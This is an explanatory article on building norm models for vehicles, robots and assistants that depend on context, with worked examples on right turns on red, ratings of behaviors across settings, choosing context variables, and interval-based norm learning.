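# Conditioning learned norm models on location, time and social setting

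## What it means for a learned norm to depend on context

A norm is a shared expectation about what people must, may or must not do in given circumstances. Drivers stop at red lights, library visitors keep their voices down, and coffee shop customers stand in line. Engineers who build automated vehicles, household robots and software assistants want their systems to follow such norms, but nobody has a complete list to program in. Engineers can instead learn the norms by fitting a norm model to records of human behavior or to human judgments about behavior. A norm model is a function that scores how acceptable an action is, or marks the actions that the system must not take.

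Norms vary with place, time and company. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do, or not to do, action A in context C, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand it of each other. They report that 95% of the norms people stated for a range of everyday scenes applied to only one scene. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, distinguish the situation (loud talk is rude in a cinema during the film), the social role (a child addresses an unrelated adult by title, while the adult answers informally) and the culture.

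Leibo and colleagues conclude that developers should not aim for one standard of appropriate behavior across all uses. Their example is a language model used in two apps, one for technical support and one for comedy writing. A joke that suits the second would annoy users of the first, and a compromise between the two styles would probably satisfy neither group. This argument is persuasive for jokes and swearing, but less so for norms that hardly vary. Every city forbids drivers from running into pedestrians, for example, and a model that had to learn this afresh for each city would waste most of its data. A norm model therefore needs some way to share what is common between contexts while keeping the differences separate.

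### Demonstrations, costs and limits

A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, such as a log of what a driver saw and did at an intersection. The most direct way to use demonstrations is to copy them, by training a model to predict the driver's action from the situation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out two weaknesses of copying. Small errors can take the system into situations the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes further errors, and the copied behavior transfers badly to an environment with different dynamics. Their survey covers an alternative, which is to learn what the driver was avoiding and leave the rest to planning.

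What the system learns in that case is a cost function, which gives each state and action a penalty. Entering an intersection illegally on red might cost 1, and waiting behind the line 0. A separate reward function describes what the system is trying to achieve, such as minus one point for every minute of the trip. Together they make a constrained decision problem: find the policy (the rule for picking actions) that collects the most reward while the expected cost stays under a limit. In symbols:

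maximize E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε

Here r is the reward, c is the cost and ε is the limit. The sum runs over the time steps t of a trip, and γ is a discount factor below 1, so later steps count for less. Liu and colleagues add a term that favors some randomness in the policy, because people are not perfectly consistent in how they act.

If costs cannot be negative and ε = 0, the system must never incur a cost, so the constraint is hard. If ε = 0.05 and we ignore the discount, the system is allowed an average of one illegal turn in twenty trips. This soft constraint seems acceptable for small courtesies but much less so for red lights.

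Inverse constrained reinforcement learning recovers c from demonstrations. The system first plans a route as if nothing were off limits and compares it with the human routes. Where its route crosses a region that the human drivers never enter, it infers a constraint. It then plans again under that constraint, repeating the process until its routes match the human ones. Most of these methods take the reward as known, because the same behavior can otherwise be explained by either a constraint or the reward. For example, a driver who sits at a red light may be obeying a ban or may be in no hurry.

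None of this yet mentions the city or the hour. Some notation will help:

- s is the state, meaning what holds at this moment on this street: the color of the light, the speed of the car, the people in the crosswalk, any signs.
- a is the action, such as turning or waiting.
- z is the set of context variables, meaning observable facts about the wider circumstances, such as the city, the venue, the hour or the kind of occasion.

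A context-dependent model learns a cost c(s, a, z) for taking action a in state s and context z, so the same action in the same state can have a cost of 0 in one city and 1 in another. A pooled model instead learns one cost c(s, a) from the records of all contexts, with no label for which context each record came from.

Mathematically, one could include the context z in the state s, but it is practical to keep them separate. The state changes from second to second and the sensors already measure it, whereas z stays the same for most of a trip and someone has to decide what it includes. Some variables could belong to either. In Liu and colleagues' example of merging onto a highway, cars can leave smaller gaps in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but need larger ones in bad weather at high speed. Speed and density clearly belong in s, but weather could go in either s or z.

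A limit averaged over all values of z can also allow frequent violations at one of them. Suppose a fleet makes 90% of its trips in San Francisco and 10% in New York, and its designers set ε = 0.05 as an average over all trips. If the fleet made no illegal turns in San Francisco, it could make one on half of its New York trips and still meet the limit. If the norm matters in each city, the limit has to hold for each value of z separately.

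### Right turns on red

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case of a norm that depends on location, which is that drivers may turn right on red in San Francisco but not in New York City. California's vehicle code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, lets drivers turn right on red after a full stop unless a sign prohibits it. New York State's rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1111*, is the same except in cities of one million people or more, which means New York City.

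Suppose a company holds 1,000 records of drivers who reach a red light, intend to turn right, and see no sign about turning. In the 600 records from San Francisco, the driver stops and then turns on red. In the 400 from New York, the driver waits for green. The pooled model receives the same s every time, so its best prediction is the overall frequency, a 60% chance of turning on red. This is wrong for both cities, because the frequency in these records is 100% in San Francisco and 0% in New York.

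More data of the same kind will not help, because the estimate mostly depends on where the company collected its data. If the company adds another 1,000 New York records, the estimate falls to 600/2,000, or 30%, although no driver has changed their behavior.

If a vehicle uses the 60% estimate to pick the likelier action, it turns in both cities and breaks the law at every such light in New York. If it instead turns at random 60% of the time, it breaks the law at six in ten of those lights and holds up traffic at four in ten in San Francisco. A method that infers hard constraints from what drivers never do would also fail, because drivers turn in 600 of the records and it would find no constraint. Giving the model the city as z removes the conflict, because drivers turn in all 600 of the San Francisco records and none of the 400 from New York.

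Each city sets a default rule for turning right on red, but a sign can reverse it at a particular intersection. New York City bans the turn but posts exceptions, and Bay News 9's *More than 300 New York City Streets Allow Right on Red* (2019) also lists nine places where drivers may turn left on red. San Francisco allows right turns on red by default but is adding signs that ban them. The city transport agency's *No Turn On Red Expansion* (SFMTA, 2026) counts 161 completed intersections as of July 29, with 12 more scheduled and 34 still to do. Where there is no sign, drivers may turn right on red in San Francisco but not in New York, so even a model with perfect vision needs to know which city it is in.

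Two further details in the New York statute show that a single variable, such as location, can leave out other conditions. A school bus carrying pupils may not proceed on red anywhere in the state, so the rule depends on the vehicle as well as the place. A large city may also allow right turns on red by passing a local law. A bill from January 2026, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 324* (2026), would order a study of allowing these turns on Staten Island. If the city allowed them, a model that had learned that right turns on red are banned throughout New York City would need an update, and records from before the change would be misleading.

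### What people do and what people approve of

Behavior often does not reveal the rule, although the example assumed it did. For this reason, Malle and colleagues define a norm by two separate conditions. Prevalence is how many people follow the instruction, and normative demand is how strongly people expect each other to follow it. Psychologists call these the descriptive and the injunctive side of a norm. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands it, so it is a widespread preference and not a norm like standing in line to order.

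Driving records can differ from the rules in both directions. Planetizen's *San Francisco Moves to Ban Right Turns on Red* (2023) quotes an advocate, Luke Bornheimer, who cites the transport agency's evaluation showing that 92% of drivers complied with signs against turning on red in the Tenderloin district. A model of behavior would give the turn about an 8% chance there, even though the rule forbids it. At New York corners where a sign permits the turn, one driver told Bay News 9 that he didn't know it was allowed and always got stuck, so a record of him waiting would look the same as a record of someone obeying a ban.

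California drivers may turn on red but do not have to, so a real San Francisco data set would include some drivers who waited, and the count would fall below 600/600. Malle and colleagues describe a scale on which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. Turning on red scores about 0.5 in San Francisco and 0 in New York, regardless of how many drivers do it. Somebody who read the pooled 60% as a score on this scale would conclude that turning is mildly encouraged, which is true in neither city.

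Prohibitions are particularly hard to learn from watching, because compliance usually leaves nothing to observe. Disapproval is better evidence, and it is central to Leibo and colleagues' definition, under which a behavior is normative when a community's conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it. But what disapproval means also depends on context. Li and colleagues describe a car in New York that plans to turn right on red and should treat a honk from cross traffic as a reason not to turn. At the corners where signs permit the turn, drivers honk at the car in front for not turning.

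The two definitions disagree when people demand something that few of them do. Leibo and colleagues could still call it a norm, while Malle and colleagues would want enough people to follow it. The choice of definition affects which labels an engineer uses. A cost function fitted to driving logs estimates what people do, while one fitted to complaints, ratings or statutes estimates what they approve of or what the law requires. A system can score well on the first and badly on the second. Malle and colleagues doubt that observation alone will be enough, and recommend starting a system with a set of known norms and letting it update them from instruction, observation and feedback.

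### Four ways to bring in the context

The simplest option is to keep one pooled model. This is right for norms that do not vary with context, and it is the baseline that any more complicated model should beat.

A second option is to train a separate model for each context, such as one cost function for San Francisco and another for New York. Each can fit its own city exactly. But every split leaves less data per model, San Francisco's pedestrian data does nothing to improve the New York model, and a vehicle that arrives in Chicago has no model to use.

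Designers can instead train one shared model that takes the context z as an input, which is the c(s, a, z) above. A driving model called AnyD takes roughly this form. Such a model learns the common parts of driving from all the data, and only the differences depend on z. But training determines how much the model uses z, and where a city has few records, its label may have little effect on the output or the model may fit noise.

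The last option leaves the learned model unchanged and supplies the local rules at run time. Li and colleagues built LLaDA to do this. It takes a driving plan, a description of the scene and anything unexpected in it, and the text of the local driver handbook. GPT-4, a language model, picks one or two keywords, the system retrieves the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 revises the plan to fit. For a right turn on red in New York, the output was not to turn unless a sign permits it, which is correct on both the rule and the exception. Li and colleagues also tested a Singapore-trained planner in Boston, where the handbook guidance reduced its planning error. They measured that error partly as distance from the path a human driver took, so the test partly measured similarity to human driving, not only compliance with the law.

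How well run-time rules work depends on how well the system identifies where it is. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) contains 5,053 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes in six countries, without naming the country. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 57.9% correctly unaided and 70.3% with the relevant local rule in the prompt. On questions about what was visible in Japanese scenes, its accuracy rose from 16.4% to 82.4%, so it had apparently been detecting the signs without connecting them to the local rule. When the supplied rule did not match the scene, accuracy dropped noticeably across the standard models, which followed the text without checking it against the picture. The test used only multiple-choice questions and open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may well check better. Still, a wrong z is a risk for every option except the pooled one.

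Psychologists face a similar choice in explaining how people follow norms that depend on context. Features of a situation seem to activate norms, often automatically, as when the sight of a library brings "be quiet" to mind. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, explore two accounts of this process. People may first recognize the kind of place they are in and then recall its whole set of norms, which resembles having one model per context. Or single features, such as a person giving a speech, may each activate their own norms without any overall classification of the setting, which is closer to a shared model with many inputs. Nobody yet knows which account is correct.

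Whichever option designers choose, they have to decide which variables go into z. The city was enough for the toy example, but the real rule also needed the sign, the type of vehicle and the date. Each added variable splits the data into smaller subsets, so designers also have to decide what a system should do in a context where it has ten records, or none. Finally, they have to determine when a context variable stands in for a group trait. A neighborhood code may help predict how people there drive or greet a delivery robot, but it may also carry information about their race or income. A system that used it could end up treating those groups differently even if no one had entered race or income as an input.

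## Choosing the context variables

A designer could give a norm model almost any fact about the circumstances, such as the city, the hour, the age of the people nearby or the color of the building across the street, but most such facts don't affect what people find acceptable. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested which ones do by asking people to rate the same behaviors in different settings. An engineer can use the same method to check a variable cheaply before collecting any driving or robot data.

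### Ratings of behaviors in settings

Price and Bouffard (1974), in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior*, asked 52 undergraduates to rate how appropriate 15 behaviors were in each of 15 situations, 225 combinations in all. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), who repeated the study about 50 years later in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, describe the original method. Price and Bouffard took the behaviors, such as talking, eating, reading, arguing, belching and sleeping, from diaries that a group of students kept for a day. The situations included a class, a church, a job interview, a bar, an elevator and a football game. The scale ran from 0 (extremely inappropriate in this situation) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

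Each rating in such a matrix has four parts. Writing a for the behavior and z for the setting, as before:

rating(a, z) = m + u(a) + v(z) + w(a, z)

Here m is the average of the whole matrix. The term u(a) is how far the average for behavior a lies above or below m, so it is low for shouting and high for eating. The term v(z) is the same measure for setting z. Price and Bouffard used the setting averages to measure what they called situational constraint. A low average means that few behaviors are acceptable in that setting. The remainder, w(a, z), is specific to the combination of behavior and setting, and statisticians call it the interaction.

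Price and Bouffard found that behaviors, settings and their combinations each accounted for a substantial share of the variation in the ratings. Differences between the students mattered less, which is encouraging for norm learning because a model can only learn a shared expectation if people largely share it. Fifty-two students are a narrow sample, but Eriksson and colleagues (2023) found similar agreement among 555 American adults. They averaged the ratings of 37 behaviors over all settings and compared men with women, older with younger people, graduates with non-graduates, and liberals with conservatives. The averages correlated at 0.97 or higher in every comparison, though the groups could still disagree about particular behaviors in particular settings.

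Averages over settings can also be misleading. In the same data, doing a jigsaw puzzle averaged 3.00 and cursing averaged 3.08, though presumably nobody finds puzzles as offensive as swearing. A puzzle takes up space and doesn't belong on a bus or in an elevator, so it scores badly in most of the 15 settings. A household robot that learned only the averages would be about as reluctant to get out a puzzle as to swear.

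### When the setting matters only in combination

A small invented example shows how a designer could discard the most important variable by mistake. Suppose people rate two behaviors in two settings on the 0 to 9 scale:

| | Library | Bar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Reading | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

A model that ignores the setting can only learn the average rating for each behavior, 5 for talking and 6 for reading. Each prediction is wrong by 3 points in both places, and a robot that picked the higher-rated behavior would choose reading even in the bar.

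Adding the setting does not necessarily help. Both settings average 5.5, so v(z) is 0 for each, and a model that only lets the setting raise or lower all behaviors together makes the same predictions as before. The squared deviations from the overall average add up to 37, of which the behavior accounts for 1, the setting for 0 and the combination for 36, so the setting matters only in combination with the behavior.

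Many engineers screen variables by how well each one predicts the outcome on its own. In this example, the setting has zero correlation with the ratings, so that check would remove it. Designers should instead ask whether the variable changes the rating of a particular behavior, and their model has to let z and a interact.

Real matrices are less extreme and have some structure that makes them easier to learn. Price (1974), in *The Taxonomic Classification of Behaviors and Situations*, grouped settings whose ratings rose and fell together, and did the same for behaviors. He found four clusters of each, and certain behavior clusters were appropriate only in certain setting clusters. If this holds more widely, a model may need to know only the type of setting, and records from one library could help it in a classroom or a museum.

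### The same matrix in many countries

A matrix from one country cannot show whether location matters as much as setting. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) reports a survey in which 6,823 people in 33 nations rated 12 behaviors in 15 settings. It compares tight cultures, which have strong norms and little tolerance for deviance, with loose ones. It also distinguishes strong settings from weak ones. A strong setting, such as a job interview, leaves people little discretion and exposes them to censure if they get it wrong, whereas a weak one, such as a public park, usually permits much more. A robot that mistakes a strong setting for a weak one will probably do more damage than one that makes the opposite mistake.

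The respondents also answered six questions about how strict norms are in their own country. About 13% of the variation in individual answers was between nations, and the rest was within them. The national averages were still very reliable (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect) because each combined many people's answers. A robot can therefore learn something dependable about the average person from the country, but rather little about the individual in front of it.

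*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 behaviors and 10 settings in 90 societies, with 25,422 participants and a six-point scale. It concludes that norms vary far more across settings than across societies. People everywhere frown on much the same things in a library or at a funeral, and someone who moves abroad can mostly rely on the norms they grew up with. This suggests that a robot that deals with everyday manners should have the setting added to z before the country.

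The survey may understate the differences between societies. Its participants were 27 years old on average and more than half were students, who may be more alike across countries than whole populations are. The samples did match representative surveys fairly well on related values, with correlations of 0.72 for attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality and 0.81 for religious belief. But local ethics rules excluded questions about kissing in Saudi Arabia and about kissing and flirting in Kuwait, so data are missing for some of the behaviors most likely to differ. The survey also covered mild behaviors that exist everywhere. A survey of manners would not reveal differences in traffic law, where a legislature can forbid in one city what is routine in the next, such as right turns on red.

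Eriksson and colleagues asked participants to choose between harms to individuals and harms to group values, such as causing someone pain or being disloyal to their own kin. Societies that gave more weight to individuals were more permissive overall, and a score for that weight explained 57% of the variation in national average ratings. The score ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. Each additional unit was associated with ratings 0.28 points higher on the appropriateness scale, so the predicted gap between the two countries is about 0.9 points. A designer could give a model this score in place of 90 country labels. Learning one slope would take far less data than learning 90 separate adjustments, but the model would miss the remaining 43% of the variation.

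The study also helps explain why settings matter. For each cell, people judged whether the main problem for someone who disapproved would be that the behavior was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Only 9% of the variation in whether people called a behavior vulgar was due to anything other than the behavior itself, compared with 60% for inconsiderate and 79% for lacking in sense. Laughing out loud is inconsiderate in a library, for example, because other people are trying to read. Vulgar behavior is therefore a good candidate for the pooled part of a norm model, while noise and disturbance need the setting or, better, information about what the people nearby are doing.

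Norms also change over time, though slowly. Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with those Gelfand and colleagues collected between 2000 and 2003. Across 22 societies, ratings rose by 0.48 points for listening to music on headphones and 0.56 for crying, and fell by 0.31 for arguing and 0.34 for flirting. These shifts are small compared with the differences between settings, but they went in the same direction in most countries. A model trained on twenty-year-old records would therefore be slightly out of date nearly everywhere, so the data should include the year of collection even if the agent never uses it as an input.

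Participants also rated how common each behavior was in each setting, and across the 150 cells these ratings correlated 0.84 with the appropriateness ratings. But people's opinions of what is common may partly reflect what they think is right, so the correlation between appropriateness ratings and actual counts of behavior could well be lower.

### Where candidate variables come from

A rating study can test only the variables its designers include. Candidate variables can come from at least three sources, each suited to a different kind of agent.

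The broadest is NormBank, a collection of about 155,000 social norms that Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, built for assistants and social robots. They borrowed their taxonomy from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a stage performance. Its five parts are:

- settings, such as a restaurant, a bus or an elevator (129 in all)
- the environment, including the time of day, season, noise, weather, crowding and country
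- roles, such as customer and server
- attributes of a person, such as age, medical condition or social class, and also race and religion
- behaviors, both the one in question and whatever else the person is doing.

Most earlier collections began with a story and asked what people should do in it. Ziems and colleagues instead gave annotators a setting and a behavior, and asked for circumstances that would make the behavior expected, okay or unexpected. For spitting at a dentist's office, for instance, one answer was that it is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient checking in. Presumably a patient in the chair may spit. This procedure works well for finding context variables because each answer is a fact that changes the status of the same behavior in the same place.

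It also finds combinations that simple rules would miss. Normally a waiter may drink soda, and people may drink soda while they work, but a waiter may not drink soda while working. A model that learned the effects of role and activity separately would get this wrong. The norms in the collection have 2.63 such conditions on average, so this example, with two, is if anything simpler than what a social robot will encounter.

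Annotators named attributes and roles most often. Conditions about the environment were less common, and many concerned time. This suggests that the people present may matter more than the place, but the counts only show how often annotators thought of a variable, not how large its effect is. Ziems and colleagues also paid a bonus for every extra condition, which encouraged creative answers and probably some padding.

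Data quality is another reason for caution. Independent raters found 82.5% of the situations sensible, meaning all their conditions could hold at once. They judged about 82% of the conditions relevant and 73% to express a human rule or expectation. But by majority vote, they marked only 55% of the situations as fully correct. Some of the disagreement arose because annotators had different knowledge. For example, one knew of a Cambodian New Year custom of honoring ancestors, while another did not and marked the behavior as unexpected. All the annotators lived in the United States, so a norm labeled with another country is often a US resident's idea of that country.

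The raters marked 61% of situations written by a version of the language model GPT-3 as correct, a higher percentage than for the human answers. Ziems and colleagues suggest that the model's answers were more conventional. If so, the human answers scored low partly because the annotators had to think of unusual cases.

The labels also mix what is required with what is common, two sides of a norm that Malle, Bello and Scheutz keep separate. "Unexpected" covers both forbidden and merely unlikely behavior, and "expected" covers both duties and habits. A robot trained on these labels could treat an odd but harmless act as a violation. Overall, the collection seems much more reliable as a list of variables to consider than as a source of the norms themselves.

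For vehicles, a more practical list comes from standard descriptions of the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a manufacturer has designed an automated vehicle to drive, such as highways in daylight without snow. The British specification PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) provide a common vocabulary for these conditions, which both divide into scenery (zones, road types, lanes, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, illumination, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). This vocabulary is useful for a norm model because engineers already have definitions for the terms, and sensors or maps can usually supply the values.

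However, the committees chose these items because they affect whether a vehicle can drive safely, not because they affect what other people will accept. Fog, for example, makes driving harder but changes few norms apart from those on speed and distance, while a funeral procession changes several norms but is no harder to drive behind than other slow traffic. The category of zones comes closest to what a norm model needs, since it includes school zones and regions with their own traffic rules. But the vocabulary covers little about occasions and social roles, so a designer of delivery robots, which share sidewalks with people, would have to add them.

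The last source is a theory of privacy. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) proposes that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the context in which people disclosed it. A patient expects a doctor to pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. In its usual form, the theory describes any flow of information with five parameters: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared, such as with consent or under a court order. If a description leaves one of these out, people often cannot say whether the flow is acceptable.

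Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) based a survey on the theory in *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*. They combined values of the theory's parameters into 3,840 information flows, such as a sleep monitor sending audio to its manufacturer under a particular condition, and had 1,731 American adults rate how acceptable the flows were. Consent from the device's owner made flows more acceptable, while indefinite storage and use for advertising made them less so. A smart-home assistant given only the device and the recipient would therefore miss a large part of the norm.

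This design is much like the behavior matrix. The researchers vary one parameter at a time, so the ratings show directly which parameters matter. The theory is limited because it covers only the sharing of information. A home robot would need it when deciding whether to tell a visitor about the owner's medication, but not when deciding whether to vacuum during dinner.

These lists come from experts or from paid annotators. Saucier, Bel-Bahar and Fernandez (2007) instead collected more than 7,000 descriptions of situations from 77 students, in the students' own words, and sorted them into locations, associations (such as being with friends), activities and processes that people experience passively. A designer can use these categories to look for gaps in a list. The vehicle vocabulary, for example, covers locations thoroughly but includes almost no associations.

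### Four tests for keeping a variable

The candidates quickly become too many. Suppose a designer took the 129 settings in NormBank and added 24 hours of the day and 50 cities. That makes 154,800 contexts, or about one NormBank norm for each. A variable should therefore pass four tests before it goes into z:

1. It changes the norm when everything else stays the same.
2. The agent can observe it at the moment of decision.
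3. Each of its values has enough data.
4. The designers know why it has its effect.

The first test of a context variable, which follows from the matrix, is whether changing it changes the norm for a particular behavior, even if the averages stay equal. Designers can run this test with a survey that describes two scenes differing in one fact, or by comparing records that match in all other respects. Observing that behavior differs between two places is not enough, because the places usually differ in many ways.

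Many social facts fail the second test. A robot may be able to tell a person's role from a uniform, but it will find it hard to tell whether two people at a table are on a first date. If the agent has to guess a variable's value, the designers should weigh the resulting errors against the benefit of including the variable.

The third test is whether most values of the variable have enough ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent ratings has a standard error of σ/√n. Eriksson and colleagues collected about 5,560 ratings worldwide for each behavior in each setting, or an average of 54 per society, with a range from 1 to 217. If σ is 1.5 points, 54 ratings give a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to tell acceptable from unacceptable, but a single rating gives 1.5, which is too large. Methods that draw on data from similar contexts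 can reduce the number of ratings needed, and researchers have begun to fill gaps with ratings predicted by language models. Even so, a variable is rarely worth including if most of its values have very few ratings.

The fourth test is the most debatable. Some norms, such as food taboos, may be accidents of culture with no deeper purpose, and a designer who insisted on a purpose would throw out real norms. It seems reasonable to accept a statute, or a convention that local people can state, as a sufficient reason. The test is still worthwhile because designers who know the reason for an effect can predict where it will stop and explain to a regulator why the system behaves differently in two places. They may also be able to replace the variable with a more direct one.

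Applied to four variables that a vehicle might use, the tests give the following results:

| Variable | Changes the norm by itself | Observable | Enough data | Known reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Yes | Yes | Only where the fleet already drives | Traffic law | Keep |
| Neighborhood | Seldom | Yes | Often not | Rarely | Drop |
| Posted speed limit | Yes | Usually | Yes | Traffic law | Keep |
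| School hours | Near schools | Partly | If schools share data | Children crossing | Keep with location |

The city qualifies as a context variable because of cases like the right turn on red. The law causes the difference in these cases, and the city's name only identifies which law applies. A designer could give the model a variable that records whether the turn is legal by default. Records from San Francisco would then help in any other city with the same rule, including cities where the company has never driven. The city label would still be useful for unwritten customs, which can't be looked up this way.

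The neighborhood fails mostly on the first test. In the Tenderloin, for example, drivers don't turn on red because signs prohibit it, so the neighborhood adds little once the model has the sign as an input. A car whose model relied on the neighborhood instead would wait needlessly at corners without signs and turn illegally at signed corners in other districts. Splitting the 600 San Francisco records in the earlier example among 40 neighborhoods would also leave only 15 for each. Because a neighborhood can stand in for race or income, a designer needs an especially good reason to use it. Street width, signs and pedestrian counts usually work better.

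A posted speed limit is close to an ideal context variable. It has few possible values, each with plenty of records, and it means the same thing on every road in the country. However, it can be hard to observe reliably, because a truck can hide a sign and a map can be out of date. The vehicle therefore needs a rule for when the sign and the map differ, such as following the lower limit until it detects another sign. Many drivers exceed the limit, so records of behavior will show a weaker effect than the law suggests.

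School zones are a real example of the two-by-two case. Many places lower the speed limit near schools while children arrive and leave. If this slows traffic by 10 miles per hour, and 1% of records come from school zones, the average effect of the hour over all roads is only 0.1 miles per hour. A designer who looked at the hour alone would discard it. Location alone is also insufficient, because the lower limit does not apply at midnight. The limit depends on both location and time, but the hour does not fully determine when it applies, because schools have holidays and half days. A flashing beacon or a school calendar would be a better input than the hour.

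### Extra inputs can make an imitator worse

Including every available variable can make a model that learns by copying people perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a driver who brakes for pedestrians in a car whose dashboard has a brake light. If the training images show only the road, the model has to learn that pedestrians cause braking. If they also show the dashboard, the model learns to brake when the light is on, because the light is on whenever the driver is braking and that pattern is easier to learn. When the model drives, the light comes on only after the model has braked, so the model may never brake for a pedestrian.

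To test this, they trained imitators on several simulated control tasks and Atari games, with and without an extra input that gave the expert's previous action. Imitators with the extra input predicted the expert's recorded actions at least as well as those without it, but scored worse when they had to act for themselves. Choosing variables by accuracy on held-out records, the usual check, would therefore favor the model that performs worse in use.

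Their remedy is to first train a single policy that can operate with any subset of the inputs switched off. They then find out which inputs to leave on, either by asking the expert what to do in a few selected situations or by letting the policy act and measuring its score. Both methods need information beyond the original records. With the second method, a policy for a vehicle would have to act in a simulator or under supervision.

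Later research has narrowed down when the problem arises. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, showed that imitators given several past frames tend to repeat the expert's last action, since actions change little from one moment to the next. They reduced this by training the model to discard information about the previous action. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that the underlying issue is feedback from the model's actions to its next inputs. They argue that in some of these cases a simulator can correct the problem without new answers from the expert.

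Leaving a variable out also has risks. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) consider an expert who knows something about the context that the learner does not. The learner can often infer it from what happens over time, but mainly if it practices in the environment during training. A learner that only studies recordings tends to treat its own past actions as evidence of the context. For example, a car without data on which city it is in might turn on red once by mistake, then treat that turn as evidence that it is in San Francisco.

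For a norm model, the feedback problem depends on whether the agent can influence the variable. Nothing a car does at an intersection changes the city, the date or the school calendar, so these are fairly safe inputs. The car's own speed or a honk from behind is riskier, because each partly results from what the car has just done. Even a variable the agent cannot influence may be misleading if it is only correlated with the real cause, as the neighborhood is with the signs. More records from the same streets will not separate the two. Designers need some records in which one is present without the other, such as corners in the Tenderloin without a sign and corners elsewhere with one.

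## Keeping a separate set of norms for each recognized setting

The most direct way to use the setting is as a lookup key. A robot that recognizes it is in a library retrieves the norms stored for libraries and ignores those stored for other settings. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) presents a version of this method simple enough to work through by hand, and later projects have borrowed its notation.

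### Norms with an uncertainty interval

Each norm consists of an operator (O for obligatory, F for forbidden or P for permitted), a setting and an action. For example, O_library(being quiet) means that being quiet is obligatory in a library. Each norm also has an interval [α, β] between 0 and 1, which describes the evidence for it. Sarathy and colleagues illustrate this by giving the duty to be quiet in a library [0.9, 1], a duty to talk there [0, 0.3] and a ban on talking there [0.3, 0.6].

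The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. The lower end, called belief, is the share of the evidence that supports the norm. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the share that contradicts it. If 50% of the evidence supports a norm that people may talk in a library, 20% contradicts it and 30% is unclear, the interval is [0.5, 0.8].

The center of the interval is the estimate, and a wider interval means there is less evidence. A robot that has never been in a library has the interval [0, 1] for talking there, while one that has heard from hundreds of evenly divided visitors might have [0.49, 0.51]. A single probability would be 0.5 in both cases, although the first robot should ask somebody and the second would learn little from asking again. A Bayesian estimate based on counts of yes and no answers could also distinguish these cases,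 but it would need a starting assumption about how likely the norm is. Sarathy and colleagues wanted to avoid that assumption because designers often cannot justify one.

### The learning algorithm

The algorithm estimates the intervals for a group of norms that share a setting and an operator, such as everything permitted in a library. Each record contains one source's verdicts on k actions: 1 for permitted, 0 for not permitted, or a third symbol for unknown. A source can be a person answering a survey, a sign, or a visitor whose behavior the robot treats as an endorsement. The steps are:

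1. Take the records and the k norms as input (lines 1 and 2).
2. List every possible combination of verdicts and put all the weight on the list as a whole, so that every norm starts at [0, 1] (lines 3 and 4).
3. For each record, and for each norm within it, set a weight p₁ for past belief and a weight p₂ for the new record, which add up to 1 (lines 5 to 7).
4. Compute the belief and plausibility that the record implies by itself (lines 8 and 9).
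5. Average these with the old values, using the two weights, and store the result (lines 10 to 13).
6. After the last record, return the interval for each norm (lines 15 to 18).

Step 4 uses these formulas:

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

Pl(N | d) = Pl(N ∩ d) / [Pl(N ∩ d) + Bel(d \ N)]

Here N is the set of combinations in which the norm holds, d is the set of combinations that fit the record, and d \ N is the part of d outside N. After a clear "yes" from a fully trusted source, every combination that fits the record includes the norm, so d \ N is empty and both formulas give 1. After a clear "no", both give 0.

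For example, if p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.2 and the first source reports yes, the new belief is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the new plausibility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, so the interval changes from [0, 1] to [0.2, 1]. If the second source then reports no, the belief becomes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the plausibility 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the interval becomes [0.16, 0.8].

The order of the answers matters because newer answers count for more. A "no" followed by a "yes" would give [0.2, 0.84]. This weighting is useful if the norm is changing, but otherwise it makes the estimate depend partly on whom the robot happened to meet last.

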